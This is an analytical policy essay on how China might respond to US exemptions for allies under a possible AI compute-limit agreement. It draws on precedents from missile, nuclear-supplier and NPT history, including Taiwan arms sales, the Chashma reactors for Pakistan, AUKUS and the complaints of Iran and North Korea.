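| Argument | Present target | Use against an allied exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Overstretched national security | Bans on Chinese products and chip controls | Good if Washington cites its own security to justify the exemption |
| Discriminatory lists | Lists of distrusted Chinese buyers | Good if the exemption names favoured companies, as the Emirati chip rule does |
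| Exclusive blocs | Pax Silica | Good if only members of the bloc receive exemptions |
| Long-arm jurisdiction | American control of trade in third countries | Poor, because China would want Washington to control a site in Abu Dhabi |
| Double standards | AUKUS | Very good |
| Equal rights to develop AI | Denial of chips | Mixed, because the Emirates have the same right |

Lin's statement in August would be especially awkward for China. If each country has the right to choose its partners, the Emirates may choose the United States, and China would have to explain why the campus was more than the result of that choice. It could reasonably answer that the right to choose a partner does not include a right to escape a common limit, but that argument is harder to make briefly at a press briefing than the original slogan.

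If Beijing protested by citing Mao's remark that major countries should not own AI, officials in Abu Dhabi could reply that China had accepted a much greater privilege for itself, such as its veto under the Scher draft.

Washington could also use the Chinese texts to defend allied exemptions. The 2023 initiative recommends "tiered and category-based management" of AI according to risk. American officials could argue that a closely inspected cluster in Abu Dhabi, used only for medical research, is less dangerous than a general-purpose one in Hangzhou and can safely have a higher limit. This argument would be much weaker for a campus that OpenAI operates.

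The white paper also suggests an argument that China could make without calling the exemption unfair. On nuclear weapons, China holds that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" to disarm. Applied to compute, this principle would mean that the United States should cut first and by the most. If negotiators added partners' chips to the American total, as Moscow wanted to do with British and French missiles, the American share of the cuts would be even larger.

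### Suspicion of the limits themselves

An exemption would do more damage if Chinese officials already suspected that the whole agreement was meant to hold China back. Previous talks gave them some reason to think so. At the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted (Singer 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*).

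Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Washington should again reject any deal that trades "chips for safety". Singer instead proposes a narrow conversation about extreme risks, beginning with how to test models for them. Under this proposal, Beijing would discuss safety while the chip controls stayed in place. Singer also argues that Chinese interest in extreme risks has grown since 2024, so the two sides may no longer be talking past each other.

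Scholars at Fudan University focus on how Scott Bessent described the talks in May. Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because it was in the lead, and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance". The scholars see "a binary logic" in the Washington debate, which they say is about preserving American dominance and stopping China from catching up. They call chips the most practical test of whether both sides are sincere about AI dialogue. But they also want the two countries to agree on safety baselines, so they distrust American motives more than the idea of AI safety.

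Paul Triolo, a former US official who worked on Chinese technology, makes a related argument about the origin of compute limits in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He writes that AI safety researchers first proposed restricting computing hardware to prevent misuse by anyone, and that policymakers in Washington then directed the idea at China. He argues that the resulting controls have blocked progress toward an international safety regime, which could not work without China.

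If that history is right, Chinese officials have mostly seen compute limits used against their own companies. An agreement to count and cap chips would impose the same kind of limit, and freezing both countries at their current levels would preserve the American lead. Neither Singer nor the Fudan authors call such limits a trap, but an official in Beijing could understandably see them as one. A small exemption for American-operated chips in Abu Dhabi might then seem to confirm that view, even if the chips made little strategic difference.

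### How much the statements predict

Chinese officials accuse Washington of overstretching national security both when it restricts chips and when it changes which software its own agencies may use. They make this accusation so widely that it is weak evidence of how much Beijing minds any particular measure. The "necessary measures" that both ministries promised in the autumn of 2026 could mean almost anything.

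The timing of the statements is more informative, because Beijing kept talking to Washington about AI while it protested. Guo condemned the new chip rule two days before Xi and Trump reached their agreement on military AI in Shenzhen. In October the commerce ministry attacked American restrictions on Chinese AI and, in the same statement, asked Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue. Beijing gave up little by continuing to talk, though, since the dialogue doesn't limit anything that China wants to build.

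China's complaints about unequal access to chemical technology evidently did not stop it from admitting inspectors under a binding treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. By the Chinese government's own count in the white paper, China had received 701 inspections under the convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member. During the same period, it campaigned against what it considered excessive restrictions on developing countries' access to chemicals.

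Guo also said that the chip rule ran counter to common understandings between the two governments, which is more worrying for an AI agreement. In Xinhua's report, he did not identify those understandings. Beijing could make a similar accusation within a day of learning about an exemption, particularly under a loose deal like Plan A, which might have no clause to check the accusation against.

A more specific warning would be better evidence of China's intentions. Semenov's 1972 statement, for example, gave both a ceiling for NATO's submarines and a Soviet response. If a Chinese official named a campus, a number of chips and a response, American negotiators should take the warning more seriously than another complaint about national security.

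## When China cited American favours to partners

At least four times since 1992, China has objected to something Washington did for a partner and tied the objection to arms control. Taiwan counts as a partner here because Washington arms it, although Beijing regards it as Chinese territory. China's prior commitments varied a good deal, which matters because leaving unproductive talks harms a government much less than breaking a written pledge.

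### Fighters for Taiwan and missiles for Pakistan

In 1991 and 1992, China joined talks on limiting weapons sales to the Middle East and promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The talks were among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who were also the five largest arms exporters. The regime is a group of exporting states that restrain sales of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

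China made its missile pledge conditional on the United States lifting sanctions. Washington had imposed them in June 1991 because Chinese companies were sending Pakistan equipment for the M-11, a short-range missile. Secretary of State James Baker obtained a spoken promise in Beijing that November, and China's foreign minister confirmed it in an unpublished letter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, China said publicly in February 1992 that it would follow the guidelines once Washington "effectively" lifted the sanctions, which Washington did in March. China's statement did not name the M-11. China maintained that the missile's 280-kilometre range put it outside the guidelines, and Washington replied that it would fly further with a lighter warhead.

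In a joint communiqué with China in August 1982, the United States said that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. On 2 September 1992, George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. The State Department's *EAP Press Guidance* (1992) cited Taiwan's ageing air force and China's purchase of Russian Su-27 fighters. Whitaker (1992), in *Peking anger at US fighter sale*, pointed to the November election and nearly 6,000 jobs in Texas, a state Bush needed to win.

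The next day Liu Huaqiu, a vice foreign minister, told the American ambassador that China "would find it difficult to stay" in the five-power talks. Within two weeks China told Washington it would not attend them. But it was still taking part in separate, larger talks on Middle Eastern arms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to Skip U.N. Talks on Mideast Arms*.

The talks that China left had been going badly. At the third round, in May 1992, China refused to let the guidelines cover missiles. It also opposed telling the other four countries about sales before delivery, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Attempt to Cut Arms Sales Makes No Progress So Far*. An agreement covering missiles would have restricted one of the few advanced weapons that China could sell abroad. The US-Taiwan Business Council and Project 2049 Institute's *Chinese Reactions to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2012)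 concludes that the F-16s appeared to offer a pretext for leaving. Both organisations want Washington to keep arming Taiwan, which gives them a reason to play down Chinese retaliation, but China's objections in May support their conclusion.

The missile shipments are harder to interpret, because some came before the F-16 decision and some after it:

- In 1988 Pakistan signed a contract for M-11 missiles, launchers and supporting equipment.
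- By April 1991 American intelligence had seen M-11 launch vehicles in Pakistan.
- By January 1992 China had reportedly delivered guidance units.
- On 2 September 1992 Bush approved the F-16s.
- In November 1992 China sent the shipment for which Washington later imposed sanctions. American officials gave this date to Scherr and Dybvik (1993), in *China, Pakistan Hit by US Sanctions for Missile Deal*.

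The last shipment, that November, was probably the most serious. *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2002) reports that Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation centre, testified in 1998 that China had delivered 34 complete M-11s. The State Department had found proof only of components at the time.

The F-16 sale can't explain the contract, which was signed four years earlier, or the launchers and guidance units, but it might explain why China delivered the missiles when it did. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, suggested that the transfer was a direct response to the sale, meant to press Washington into cancelling it. A secret shipment that China denied would be an odd way to apply pressure, though Chinese officials may have assumed that American satellites would see it. Pakistan also reportedly paid $83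 million toward the 1988 contract when the equipment arrived in late 1992, which makes the transfer look more like the delivery of an old order than a response to the sale.

In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions over the November shipment. Liu summoned the ambassador again and said that China had no choice but to "reconsider its commitment" to the missile guidelines. According to PTI (1993), his main argument was that China had made the pledge on condition that Washington remove the 1991 sanctions, and Washington had now brought sanctions back. He denied that China had violated the guidelines. He then raised the F-16s as interference in China's internal affairs, but this was a countercharge and not China's formal ground for reconsidering.

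China never carried out the threat. In October 1994 it reaffirmed the pledge and agreed to judge missiles by the range they were inherently capable of, which in Washington's view settled the argument about the M-11. In return, the United States waived the sanctions that had kept China from launching American satellites. The F-16 sale was still going ahead, and Taiwan received its first aircraft in 1997. If the fighters had been the real obstacle, China would probably have held out until the sale was cancelled.

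Medeiros (2001) found in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* that China gave missile pledges in 1991, 1994 and 2000, each time after Washington had imposed or threatened sanctions. China did not keep the pledges well, but its lapses did not rise and fall with American arms sales to Taiwan. In 1994 and 1995 Washington notified Congress of less than half a billion dollars in new arms for Taiwan, compared with $7.7 billion in 1992. Yet in mid-1995 the CIA reportedly found that China had just sent Pakistan more missile parts.

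Beijing sometimes proposed an explicit trade. According to a 1998 account cited by the US-Taiwan Business Council and Project 2049 Institute, Chinese officials offered to give up missile-related sales to Iran if Washington denied Taiwan missile defences. Beijing could have used the sales as leverage in this way even if it had wanted to make them anyway.

### An exemption for India and reactors for Pakistan

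China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004. The group's members set conditions for nuclear exports by consensus, and since 1992 they have required any buyer that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state to open all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. Pakistan does not meet this condition, so members may not sell it reactors. China already had contracts for two reactors at Chashma when it joined, and the group let it complete them. Hibbs (2011) recounts in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* that, according to people present at the time, China said it would sell Pakistan no more power reactors and listed the goods it still owed under its earlier agreement with Pakistan.

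In July 2005 the United States promised India civilian nuclear trade. India had never joined the NPT, had tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998, and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors. Nuclear suppliers had founded the NSG in response to the 1974 test. The United States now needed the group, which then had 45 members, to exempt India from the inspection rule. In exchange, India would separate its civilian reactors from its weapons programme and open them to inspection.

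Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance to India's exemption. At a meeting in Vienna in August 2008, they asked for conditions: an end to trade if India tested another weapon, a ban on selling it the technology to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and regular reviews of the exemption by the group. The meeting ended without agreement.

The group met again two weeks later. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly restated his country's voluntary moratorium on testing, which gave the sceptics a commitment they could cite. Bush administration officials telephoned the sceptics' governments at the highest levels. Members also told one another that they had no plans to sell India the most sensitive technology, and several said on the record that they believed a new test would end the trade. By the last night Austria,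 Ireland and New Zealand were almost the only holdouts, and they gave way on 6 September. Any one of them could have blocked the exemption under the consensus rule, but it would then have had to answer to Washington and New Delhi.

China could have blocked the decision too. Its delegates raised doubts late in the talks but let it pass, and told the group that they supported it on the principle of "non-discrimination". That principle was useful to China because it could also help justify sales to another customer China had in mind. Hibbs (2010), in *The Breach*, thought it reasonable for China to expect the same tolerance from Washington in return.

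China confirmed in 2010 that it would build two more reactors, Chashma-3 and -4, in Pakistan. Its foreign ministry formally defended the project as part of a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, made the year before China joined the NSG. If that agreement covered the reactors, China could have sold them even if Washington had never sought an exemption for India. But the defence contradicted what China had told the group in 2004, and most members who commented on it rejected it.

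China used the Indian precedent as a political argument alongside its formal one. Joshi, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, writes that Chinese officials also justified the sale by citing the American deal with India, and Pakistan had been demanding equal treatment since 2005. China could have made this a formal claim by asking the NSG for a second exemption. But a request would have conceded that the rule applied, and the group might well have refused, since the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China relied instead on its claim of an old contract, which required no vote.

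The timing does not show how much the exemption mattered. China and Pakistan had begun preparing for more reactors before the American deal with India. But in 2006, when Pakistan wanted to conclude the purchase, China preferred to wait to see whether India would get its exemption. According to a leaked cable that Joshi cites, a Chinese official told an American diplomat that year that reports of two new reactors were baseless and that China would keep its NSG commitments. The official may have been hiding the plan. Even so, China announced the sale only after the exemption was granted. The most likely explanation is that China already wanted to sell the reactors and the exemption made the sale politically easier, because the United States, the government best placed to object, had just rewritten the same rule for its own partner.

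China reportedly offered soft loans for as much as 82 percent of the roughly $1.9 billion price, so profit can't have been the main attraction. It gained closer ties with Pakistan, some balance against India's new partnership with Washington, and a foreign showcase for its reactor industry.

China faced almost no consequences for the breach. At the NSG's 2010 meeting several members asked for an explanation, and Chinese officials answered vaguely that their exports would follow the guidelines. In March 2011 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved inspections for the new reactors without objection. That month a senior American diplomat called the reactors "inconsistent" with China's commitments, but the United States took no action. It needed Chinese votes for sanctions on Iran and Pakistani help against the Taliban. The NSG's public statement in June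 did not mention the reactors. The group's guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalties, and expelling China would have freed a large exporter from all of them.

Hibbs had suggested in 2010 that Washington should at least demand a concession in return, such as Pakistan dropping its opposition to talks on ending the production of bomb material. Nobody obtained such a concession. Joshi had predicted that China would find it extremely difficult to trace any further reactors to the old agreement, but in 2013 China agreed to supply two far larger reactors near Karachi, of about 1,100 megawatts each. Since 2016 it has also opposed India's admission to the NSG, arguing that members should belong to the NPT.

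A compute agreement could easily leave China the same route. If it honoured existing contracts, as treaties that restrict trade often do, China could announce a data centre in Pakistan under an earlier cooperation agreement and cite American favours to Abu Dhabi only when other governments complained. Negotiators could prevent this by making each side list its existing contracts, with chip counts, in the text itself, since China's 2004 list was evidently too informal to bind it.

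### Submarines for Australia and South Korea

China joined the NPT in 1992 as one of its five nuclear-armed members and promised not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain announced the AUKUS submarine plan in September 2021. Under a schedule published in 2023, the United States would sell Australia three to five submarines from the early 2030s, and Australia and Britain would then build others to a new design.

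The treaty does not forbid naval reactors. Standard inspection agreements let a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection while the material powers a submarine, although no state without nuclear weapons has yet used that provision. The problem is that American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Australia says it will receive the fuel in sealed reactors, will not enrich or reprocess uranium, and will accept special inspection arrangements.

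Chinese diplomats called the plan a double standard from the start, and a foreign ministry spokesman described it as "extremely irresponsible". Since then they have mainly raised procedural challenges at the IAEA. They got AUKUS onto the board's agenda and argued that all member states should negotiate the inspection arrangements, not just Australia and the agency. In September 2022 China circulated a critical resolution at the agency's annual conference, then withdrew it when too few governments supported it. China repeated these objections in its white paper of November 2025.

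In October 2025 Donald Trump said he had approved nuclear-powered submarines for South Korea as well, and a joint statement in November confirmed it. Seoul had argued it needed them to track North Korean and Chinese submarines. The plan required a further agreement on fuel, because the two countries' civil nuclear agreement rules out military use. South Korean officials spoke of using low-enriched uranium. Part of China's objection to AUKUS would then not apply to South Korea's submarines, though its military concern would be unchanged.

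Beijing reacted much more gently to South Korea's plan than it had to Australia's. The foreign ministry said it hoped both countries would fulfil their nonproliferation obligations and promote regional peace. China's ambassador in Seoul added that the plan went beyond commerce and affected the nonproliferation regime. Xi met South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, two days after Trump's announcement, and Lee made a state visit to Beijing in January 2026. Chinese leaders were courting Lee, whereas relations with Australia in 2021 had been close to their worst in decades. If China treated compute exemptions the same way, it might complain more loudly about one for Israel than about one for the Emirates, whose business it wants.

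China remains a member of the NPT in 2026 and has not loosened its commitments in any way that it links to either submarine plan. It has good reasons to stay, because the treaty recognises its nuclear weapons, sets no limit on how many it builds, and bars Australia, Japan and South Korea from having any. In the terms used earlier for an AI agreement, the NPT is worth a great deal to China and its collapse would be worth very little. China does not want Australia to have eight or so of these submarines, but it would be much worse off militarily if Japan and South Korea acquired nuclear weapons.

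China also had little to gain from a matching exemption. It already has nuclear submarines, and Pakistan, the partner most likely to want one, is outside the NPT. AUKUS may still give China or Russia an easily cited precedent to help justify transferring nuclear submarines to a partner some day.

### Nuclear talks suspended over Taiwan

The commitment at stake in 2024 was the weakest of all. On 6 November 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for rare talks on nuclear arms control. The talks produced no joint statement and did not bind China to any limit or even to a second meeting.

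Washington continued to arm Taiwan, approving four packages of electronics, F-16 spare parts and drones between December 2023 and June 2024. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) puts their total value at about $1 billion. In April 2024 Congress provided a further $2 billion to finance Taiwanese arms purchases.

On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China had decided to "hold off" discussing another round of arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. He also blamed other American actions that had damaged trust, and said that China would keep communicating if Washington respected its core interests. Lin seems to have been explaining something China had already done. He was answering a question about American officials' complaints that China had declined a second meeting (Wang, *Arms control consultations with US halted*,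 2024). In January a White House official had been urging Beijing to respond to American proposals on reducing risk (AFP, *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024).

China had its own reasons to avoid a second round of talks. American negotiators wanted to learn about China's nuclear forces, which the Pentagon put at more than 500 warheads in 2023 and expected to pass 1,000 by 2030. A government expanding a smaller arsenal gains little from describing it to a rival with several thousand warheads. Kulacki's *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024) gives more weight to Chinese disappointment. Chinese officials had hoped for some sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor. Four months after the official talks, an unofficial meeting of experts in Shanghai left one longtime Chinese participant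 saying he had "lost heart". The two explanations are compatible, and the arms sales are not central to either.

Beijing often suspends talks to show displeasure. It stopped military exchanges in October 2008, after Washington notified Congress of about $6.5 billion in arms for Taiwan, and again in January 2010. Both times the exchanges resumed within about a year. In 1999 it cancelled nearly all its nonproliferation talks with Washington for over a year, though the cause was NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade rather than a favour to a partner. Even then, Medeiros notes, Chinese and American officials met in Beijing to prepare for the NPT's 2000 review conference, which both sides wanted to succeed.

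China does not always suspend talks over arms sales to Taiwan. In December 2025 Washington approved arms packages worth about $11 billion, more than ten times the value of those that preceded the 2024 suspension. China imposed sanctions on American defence companies and held large military exercises around the island, but five months later it agreed to talk about AI safety.

### Cause or excuse

The table places each response on the scale introduced earlier. The missile pledge has its own row because China treated it differently from the five-power talks.

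| Case | Reason China gave | What it probably wanted anyway | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-power talks, 1992 | F-16s for Taiwan | Freedom to sell missiles | Suspended talks |
| Missile pledge, 1992–94 | Renewed American sanctions, with the F-16s as a countercharge | Missile sales and a stronger Pakistan | Partial noncompliance and a threat to withdraw |
| Chashma-3 and -4, 2010 | The 2003 agreement, with India as a political precedent | Reactor exports and a balance against India | A matching exemption taken without consent, so partial noncompliance |
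| AUKUS, from 2021 | Double standards | Fewer allied submarines nearby | Protest |
| Nuclear talks, 2024 | Arms for Taiwan | Secrecy about a growing arsenal | Suspended talks |

If American favours caused China's conduct, China would have behaved differently without them. That is plausible for the five-power talks, but only in a narrow sense. Without the F-16s, Chinese diplomats would probably have attended the next meeting but still refused to discuss missiles, so the favour affected China's attendance more than what it was willing to accept. The causal explanation is weak for the M-11s, because the trade began years earlier and continued after China renewed its pledge. In 2024, China seems to have been avoiding a second meeting for months before it publicly mentioned Taiwan.

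"Excuse" fits these cases better, but it is too simple for Chashma, because the Indian exemption also weakened the rule and left Washington poorly placed to enforce what remained. A favour can therefore contribute to a breach without creating the motive for it, and this is probably the greater danger in an AI agreement. China might want to build a large data centre in Pakistan whether or not Abu Dhabi received an exemption, but the exemption would make other governments less willing to stop it.

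Penalties seem to have influenced China more than the size of the American favour did. Sanctions that stopped satellite launches got China to renew its missile pledge, even though the F-16 sale went ahead. Nobody penalised China for the Chashma reactors, and it went on to sell larger ones. These are only two cases, and China also wanted good relations with Washington much more in 1994 than in 2010.

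The cases are also a biased sample, since each was included because China complained about a favour. A fair test would add favours that drew no substantial Chinese response and breaches unconnected to any favour. Between 1994 and 2000 Washington notified Congress of more than thirty arms sales to Taiwan, and the US-Taiwan Business Council and Project 2049 Institute found no substantial Chinese action in response. Between late 1994 and mid-1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are useful for enriching uranium, for a nuclear site closed to inspectors. A vice foreign minister defended the sale as peaceful nuclear cooperation. Both kinds of case weaken the link between favours and China's conduct. Evidence about China's motives is thin throughout, because it comes mostly from American intelligence and outside analysts, and Beijing has not opened its records.

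Two of the four episodes concern Taiwan, and they may be a poor guide to how China would react to exemptions for the Gulf or Europe. When Washington arms Taiwan, China complains that the United States is interfering in Chinese territory and breaking its promise of 1982. An equal favour to a Chinese partner would not address that complaint, though it could address one about unequal rules, as the reactors for Pakistan did. An exemption for data centres in Taiwan would prompt both complaints and would be by far the hardest for Beijing to tolerate.

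None of the rules in the table limited something China was trying to build for itself. The missile guidelines and the NSG's rules restricted what China could sell, and the NPT does not cap China's arsenal. A cap on AI training would limit what China could build, so China would give up more by complying with it than it did in any of these cases.

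## Whether nuclear double standards caused noncompliance or only excused it

Governments have complained about nuclear double standards for nearly sixty years, and the NPT's terms are unequal. More than 180 members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, while five others may keep theirs. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they built their weapons without breaking the treaty. If unequal treatment alone led states to break rules, many of those 180 should have done so. The IAEA's board has found six in noncompliance with their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

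### India's refusal of "nuclear apartheid"

India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. The best-known defence of the tests came a few months later from Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) first argued that the NPT's members had made five arsenals legitimate forever by extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995. A treaty banning nuclear tests followed in 1996, after the nuclear powers had carried out more than 2,000 tests. At China's insistence, he wrote, it included a clause preventing it from taking effect until India and 43 other states joined. Singh called the clause coercive, although it put no legal duty on India and in practice gave India a veto.

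Singh also complained that most of the world was protected by some country's nuclear weapons while Africa and southern Asia were not. He called these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

Much of the essay is about danger, though the phrase suggests an argument about fairness. China had attacked India in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964 and later helped Pakistan with nuclear and missile technology. He argued that Washington was unable or unwilling to stop that help, and wrote that India's "lone touchstone" was national security. The double standard that worried him most had benefited India's main rival. Equal leniency toward a country like Argentina would have been just as unfair to India but much less dangerous.

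Vajpayee gave a simpler explanation in a private letter to Bill Clinton on the day of the first tests. A critic in South Asia Citizens Wire noticed that the letter mentioned the threat from China and Pakistan but not nuclear apartheid. But the letter was also meant to persuade Clinton, and Vajpayee may have thought he would be more receptive to a security argument.

The NPT's extension in 1995 came too late to explain why India built nuclear weapons, though it might help explain why Prime Minister Narasimha Rao wanted to test them when he did. According to Indian Defence Review, Rajiv Gandhi ordered the weapons programme in 1988, in response to Pakistan's. India was ready to test within about two years but held back because its economy could not withstand sanctions. After the extension, Rao ordered tests, then called them off under American pressure. Brookings' *Nuclear Weapons and Conflict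 in South Asia* similarly traces India's decision to events of the preceding six to ten years, most of which pushed India toward some kind of breakout.

Domestic politics mattered too. Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party had been in office for only two months when India tested, and some scholars emphasise its ideology and electoral calculations. Singh denied this, arguing that a single simple device would have been enough to please voters. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* describes a wider consensus that India needed nuclear weapons for its security, and a public desire for international recognition. It suggests that another government might well have tested sooner or later. An Indian critic in Himal rejected the security case on the grounds that India's relations with China had improved and the nuclear threat to India had fallen.

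India's conduct afterwards suggests that it objected more to its own place in the unequal order than to the inequality itself. Singh offered to make India's halt on further testing legally binding, and he titled the last section of his essay "Join the Club". Ten years later, India accepted an exemption from nuclear trade rules that Pakistan could not get.

As Singh pointed out, India's nuclear tests broke no treaty that the country had joined. India's example is therefore more relevant to whether China would sign an unequal AI agreement than to whether it would later break one.

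### Iran's inspections and Israel's arsenal

Iran joined the NPT in 1970, and both the Shah and the Islamic Republic objected to Israel staying outside it. In 1974 the Shah's diplomats, with Egypt as co-sponsor, asked the United Nations to support a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. In 2015 Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement at an NPT conference, demanded that Israel join the treaty. Iran did face closer inspection than Israel, which outside experts think has about 90 warheads. Inspectors regularly visited Iran's declared sites, but Israel has never opened its reactor at Dimona to them.

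But Iran's conduct changed while Israel's status stayed the same. Iran concealed its work on uranium enrichment for nearly two decades, until exiles exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2015 it accepted strict limits and unusually close inspections in return for sanctions relief. It began exceeding those limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal and restored sanctions. Sanctions and their removal explain these changes better than Israel's arsenal does.

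On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's parliament then barred inspections unless the Supreme National Security Council approved them, citing the safety of nuclear sites and scientists. Inspectors left in early July and returned in late August to watch the refuelling of a power reactor. By November they had carried out about a dozen inspections, none at the three sites the United States had bombed. Iran had agreed in September on steps to restore access, but cancelled the agreement after the board passed another critical resolution in November.

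The war that the United States and Israel began in February 2026 shifted the debate to leaving the treaty. In September lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's Presiding Board, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In October Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described Tehran as at a crossroads. In mid-November Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported an intense debate, even though the American midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for now. On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said lawmakers would quickly pass an exit law once the country's leaders decided on one, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's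 *Fars* (2026). Iran was therefore still a member almost nine months after the war began.

The stated reasons have changed. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) attributes the calls for withdrawal to lost confidence in nuclear safeguards after attacks on Iran's sites, and says the calls have also come from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader. In Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), the senior lawmaker Qashqavi likewise questions whether the treaty is still relevant after the attacks. The main complaint, that membership failed to protect Iran, would be serious even if Israel had no nuclear weapons. There is also a complaint about fairness, because a state outside the treaty bombed a member's inspected facilities and the IAEA's board continued to criticise the member.

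The attacks made staying in the treaty less valuable to Iran. Its leaders have still hesitated to leave, probably because leaving would make another attack more likely and give Russia and China less reason to defend Iran diplomatically.

### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT twice. The first time, in March 1993, it objected to a large American and South Korean military exercise, and to an IAEA demand to visit two sites that inspectors thought might show how much plutonium it had made. It accused the agency of bias and of relying on American intelligence. In June, after talks with Washington, it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

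North Korea's second announcement that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on 10 January 2003, gave several reasons. George W. Bush had placed the country in an "axis of evil" and, by its account, made it a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack. The United States had also stopped delivering fuel oil promised in a 1994 agreement. Finally, North Korea accused the IAEA of being a tool of American policy because it condemned North Korea while overlooking American violations.

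Only the complaint about the IAEA concerned unequal treatment, and it focused more on biased enforcement than on the privileges of the five nuclear powers. The other complaints were security claims or accusations that Washington had broken a bargain.

The concessions a government asks for can be better evidence of its motives than its grievances. In October 2002 North Korea asked the United States for a non-aggression treaty, which would not have made inspections fairer. It also had something to hide, since inspectors had found in 1992 that its plutonium declarations did not match their samples. Its complaints that the inspectors were biased came after that finding, which it had good reason to discredit.

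Complaining about nuclear double standards didn't help North Korea much abroad. After it tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, the Security Council, including China and Russia, voted unanimously for sanctions.

### Egypt and Brazil complained and stayed

Egypt's grievance about Israel is at least as strong as Iran's. Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1981, after making peace with Israel, even though Israel had not joined. Its best chance to press the issue came in 1995, when members had to decide whether to extend the treaty. Egypt led a group of Arab states that resisted an indefinite extension while Israel remained outside the treaty. To win them over, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution that called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and urged states in the region that had not joined the NPT to do so. The resolution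 did not name Israel or set a deadline. Members then extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

Egypt had given up its main leverage for a promise with no deadline. In 2010 the members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but in November 2012 Washington announced that it would not take place that year. On 29 April 2013 Egypt's delegates walked out of an NPT preparatory meeting in Geneva in protest. Egypt remained a member, continued to accept inspections and attended the next year's meeting. On the scale used here for Chinese responses, the walkout counts as suspending talks.

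Egypt has retaliated more effectively by refusing new commitments. It will not accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, and it has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It usually cites Israel as the reason. At the NPT's five-yearly review in 2015, Egypt also pressed for a firm deadline for the conference on the Middle East zone. The United States, Britain and Canada refused, and the review ended without an agreed text.

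Brazil called the NPT discriminatory for three decades and stayed out, while its armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme. Civilian governments then settled Brazil's rivalry with Argentina, and in 1991 both agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites and accept IAEA inspections. Brazil joined the NPT in September 1998, four months after India tested nuclear bombs and denounced the same inequality.

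Like Egypt, Brazil has rejected the Additional Protocol. Its 2008 defence strategy said the country would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. In 2004 Brazil hid parts of its centrifuges from inspectors, though it gave commercial secrecy as the reason and reached a compromise with the agency.

Both countries had other reasons for restraint. Egypt receives about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, and Brazil wanted trade, foreign technology and good relations with Argentina. Both countries stayed within the rules because of those interests, but still did not accept stricter ones.

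### How evenly Washington treated its friends

Historical research supports a weaker version of the charge that Washington applied a double standard by letting its friends build nuclear weapons. In *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) used declassified documents and interviews to study Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, which many writers treat as exceptions to American policy. They found that the United States tried to prevent a bomb in each case and, when that failed, made deals to stop the country from testing, announcing its weapons or passing on nuclear material. Washington had pressed Taiwan, South Korea and West Germany harder, and none of them got the bomb.

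A review of an earlier book by Rabinowitz, *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, describes these deals less favourably, as turning a "blind eye" as long as nobody tested a weapon. Both accounts could be accurate at different times. A government that cannot stop a friendly state's programme may settle for keeping it quiet, but a rival will see little difference between that and permitting it.

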